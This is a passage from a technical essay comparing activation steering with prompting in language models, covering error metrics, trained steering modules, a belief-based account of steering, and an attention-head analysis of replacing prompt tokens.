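To measure how well a steering method copies a prompt, they use the relative error

‖Δᵢ − δᵢ‖ / ‖Δᵢ‖

where δᵢ is the change that the steering method has caused at that token and layer. The error is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for no steering at all. Its relation to cosine is simple. If δ is m times as long as Δ and their cosine is c, then

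error² = 1 − 2mc + m²

If the length m is more than twice the cosine c, the error exceeds 1, which is worse than doing nothing. The error is smallest when m = c, where it equals √(1 − c²). With a cosine of 0.5, that minimum is 0.87, so even a vector of the best length removes only 13% of the error. With a cosine of 0.9, it is 0.44.

A constant vector can do badly even when its direction is exactly right. Suppose a prompt shifts one token by 2 and another by 0.2 along the same direction, and steering shifts both by the average, 1.1. The cosine is 1 at both tokens, but the relative errors are 0.45 and 4.5, which average about 2.5. This may partly explain why the error of single-layer vectors rose above 1 at the layer where Heyman and Vandeputte added them. The exact figure depends on how they averaged; in this example, pooling the two tokens before dividing gives 0.63 instead of 2.5.

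These figures can be compared with the error from swapping one instruction for an equivalent one, mentioned earlier. If the two instructions produce equally strong shifts with a cosine of 0.7, that error is 0.77 on this scale, so a steering method with an error of 0.77 would match the original instruction's shift as closely as a paraphrase does.

They then adjusted each method's strength until a judge's coherence score matched the prompt's average, and recorded the trait score at that strength. This measures how much of the trait each method produces without making the answers less coherent than prompting does. The table gives average trait scores over evil, sycophancy and hallucination on a scale of 0 to 100. The trained methods in the middle rows learned to reproduce the prompt's shift in activations.

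| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector with a strength for each token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors with a strength for each token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
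| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The first row uses the persona-vector recipe, which builds vectors from the same instructions as the prompt in the last row. That shared origin should raise the vector's cosine with the effect of prompting, yet in Llama-3.2-3B steering with the vector scores 28.9, against 91.5 for the prompt. Allowing less coherent answers, with a coherence score of 80, raises the vector's score to 46.1. The vector produces some of the trait, but most of the instruction's effect is missing.

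The lower rows make it less clear that steering works well because it copies prompting faithfully. Varying the strength from token to token helped a great deal when the researchers steered at one layer. When they steered at every layer, constant vectors did about as well as varying ones, even though the effect of prompting is far from constant across tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model redistributes the added vectors to the appropriate tokens in later layers.

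Tests with format instructions, such as requests for JSON output or an answer without commas, separate behaviour from activations more sharply. For these instructions, one version of a single-layer module learned to reproduce the prompt's shift in activations. Another version of the same module learned only to make the prompted model's response likely, regardless of its effect on activations. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the instruction.

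| Model | No steering | Trained on activations | Trained on responses | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9 | 29.3 | 62.8 | 72.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6 | 39.0 | 54.9 | 66.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8 | 22.3 | 62.7 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4 | 47.5 | 66.1 | 85.7 |

In every model, the module trained without the prompt's activations behaved more like the prompt than the one trained on them. For several kinds of instruction, training on activations barely reduced the error, so a single direction apparently can't represent what those instructions do. This is evidence against the claim that prompting amounts to adding a vector. For persona traits, however, modules trained on activations did better.

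### When imitation is the aim

Circularity does no harm if the purpose is to imitate a prompt. A developer may want the effect of an instruction without putting it in the context, or may want to adjust its strength. The steering method is then meant to match the prompt's shift, and the test is whether it works on new questions. Heyman and Vandeputte train on the shifts they want to reproduce and judge the result by the trait score and coherence of new answers. Ye and colleagues also use success rates to support their tail subtraction method, which copies the mean shift.

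Modules trained to imitate a prompted model's activations can steer better than the prompt does. On AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts per model scored from 0 to 2, the all-layer modules trained on activations scored 0.871 in Gemma-2-2B, where prompting scored 0.731. In Gemma-2-9B they scored 1.120 against 1.075. The modules did better even though they were copying how each model processes text written by a larger language model under an instruction.

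The defence covers the tool but not explanations drawn from it. In the persona experiments, the judge filtered out unsuccessful prompts, so the modules learned to imitate only successful ones. They also learned from five instructions for each trait, which is enough for a tool that never has to handle others, but not for a claim about instructions in general. Using the vector to detect a trait that nobody requested also goes beyond imitating a prompt, so it needs evidence from behaviour without instructions, such as the transfer between instructed and spontaneous deception.

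### Prompts and steering as changes in belief

Two theories explain why steering and prompting might be interchangeable. The first is the belief account of Bigelow and colleagues, in which steering shifts a model's prior log odds for a concept, such as "I am a narcissistic character", and examples in the prompt add evidence for it. Steering with strength m adds an amount proportional to m. N examples add an amount proportional to Nᵏ, with k below 1 because each further example counts for less. The log odds of behaving like the character are then

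b + am + dNᵏ

where b is the model's initial leaning, and a and d say how strongly it responds to steering and to examples. With invented values of b = −6, d = 1 and k = 0.5, the probability of the behaviour is:

| Examples in the prompt | No steering | Steering adds 2 | Steering adds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

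Steering that adds 2 to the log odds raises the probability by 10 percentage points after 4 examples and by 38 after 16. It also reduces the number of examples needed to reach an even chance from 36 to 16. In this theory, a slight increase in steering can cause a sudden change in behaviour if the examples have already brought the model close to an even chance.

The probability might not have followed an S-shaped curve as examples accumulated, the effect of steering might have levelled off as its strength grew, or that effect might have disappeared once the prompt contained many examples. Bigelow and colleagues tested all three possibilities with up to 128 examples and predicted the results at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. They repeated the tests on versions of Qwen and Gemma, and on a task in which the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative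 sentences. In the persona datasets, "Yes" was the matching answer to half of the questions and "No" to the other half, so a vector that only made the model say "Yes" more often would not have produced more matching answers overall.

The account constrains hidden states much less than it constrains behaviour. The answer to a yes-or-no question depends on one number, the log odds, so to first order a steering vector's effect on that answer depends only on its projection onto the gradient of the log odds. Adding a component orthogonal to the relevant gradients would change the vector's direction, but the formula would fit the behaviour as well as before. The fit therefore can't support a claim that examples and steering move activations in the same direction.

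Even the additive effect of steering and examples could arise without any belief about a character, if v shifts the log odds by the same amount in every context. A stricter test would use examples about one kind of question to predict answers to another. If the examples raise a belief that the model is a narcissistic character, they should also change free-form answers and responses to statements unlike those in the prompt, in proportion to how much steering changes them.

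### Replacing a prompt token with a steered one

The second theory concerns the mechanism. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) ask when steering an existing token can reproduce an added prompt token's effect on an attention head. A head's output at the current token is a weighted average over the tokens it can see. Each token's value is what it contributes to the average, and its weight depends on how well its key matches the current token's query. Keys and values are linear functions of each token's activation.

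Suppose the last input token has weight A and value X, and an added prompt token has weight B and value Y. Together they contribute AX + BY to the weighted sum and A + B to the total weight. The steered version has no prompt token, but the last input token makes both contributions alone if its weight becomes A + B and its value becomes the average (AX + BY)/(A + B).

For example, suppose the other tokens have a combined weight of 2 and a value of 0, and let A = 1, X = 1, B = 1 and Y = 5. The prompted output is (0 + 1 + 5)/4 = 1.5. Changing the last token's value to 3 and its weight to 2 gives (0 + 6)/4, which is also 1.5. Changing only the value gives (0 + 3)/3 = 1.

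The displacement that achieves this is

r = (B / (A + B)) (h_p − h_t) + cz

where h_p and h_t are the activations of the prompt token and the last input token. The first term gives the token the right value. The second corrects its weight, using a direction z that changes the match between key and query but leaves the value alone. The theorem's condition is that such a z exists. This is the same freedom that makes steering vectors non-unique, at the scale of one head: a direction that the value ignores is free to do something else.

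Experiments couldn't refute this exact match, because r contains the prompt token's own activation and is found by solving for agreement. The match also assumes a single head in one layer, with all other activations fixed and no normalisation or positional encoding. Zhu and Zhu don't claim that steering is equivalent to prompting in a whole model.

Reusing the same displacement could fail when the current token changes, as it does with every new word. The theory guarantees that the match holds for any change in the query that is orthogonal to two particular directions. For other changes, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from the matching set. Each additional prompt token or steered token can add one more direction to which the change must be orthogonal. For a head whose queries have 128 entries, a prompt of 127 tokens and one steered token could leave no direction of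 change for which the match is guaranteed.

In 100 examples that used OLMo 3 7B's actual attention computation, the error was very small at zero distance and grew as the query moved away. It also tended to grow with the number of prompt or steered tokens. These results support the theory's geometry for short prompts. They also suggest that the long system prompts people use in practice will be hard to reproduce with one fixed vector.

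Zhu and Zhu then compared the constructed displacement with a difference in means from a separate dataset of harmful and harmless requests. To construct the displacement, they appended a safety instruction to each request and solved for the vector that best reproduced the instruction's effect on all attention heads at the first generated token. The cosine between the two directions was positive at every layer they evaluated. This comparison isn't circular, since only the displacement was built using the instruction. But the displacement that exactly reproduces the instruction's effect varies with the prompt and context, and may not exist for all heads at once. Zhu and Zhu call the two directions highly correlated in their main text but describe the alignment as partial in their appendix. Repeating the calculation with an instruction about politeness would show how much of the alignment is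 specific to safety.

The theory also led them to steer only briefly. They added the difference in means at the last prompt token, or at five positions starting there, and then let the model continue without steering. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control that steering at every token gives, and it reduced the model's accuracy on other questions less. This fits the comparison with prompts, which also act through the initial context, but it shows that a small early change may be enough. In one of their examples, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and the refusal followed without further steering.

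Two of the tasks compare a vector with the instruction it came from. Zhu and Zhu used 50 problems to build one vector from the effect of asking for a mathematical answer in a box and another from the effect of asking for it in plain text, then tested both on 400 other problems. Prompting did well on boxed answers, but steering gave stronger control over plain ones. They suggest that the models tend toward boxed answers, and that an instruction alone may not overcome this tendency. A vector can apparently succeed where the prompt is weak, so its success doesn't measure how well it reproduces the prompt's effect. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompted runs used a fuller instruction, placed in the system message.

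Zhu and Zhu leave open how the effect of a brief push lasts. The push might change a state that persists in the model's activations, or it might change only the first few words, which then guide the rest as ordinary context. Researchers could test this by running the steered answer back through the model with and without the initial push. If the activations near the end of the answer were the same in both runs, the lasting effect would come from the words alone.
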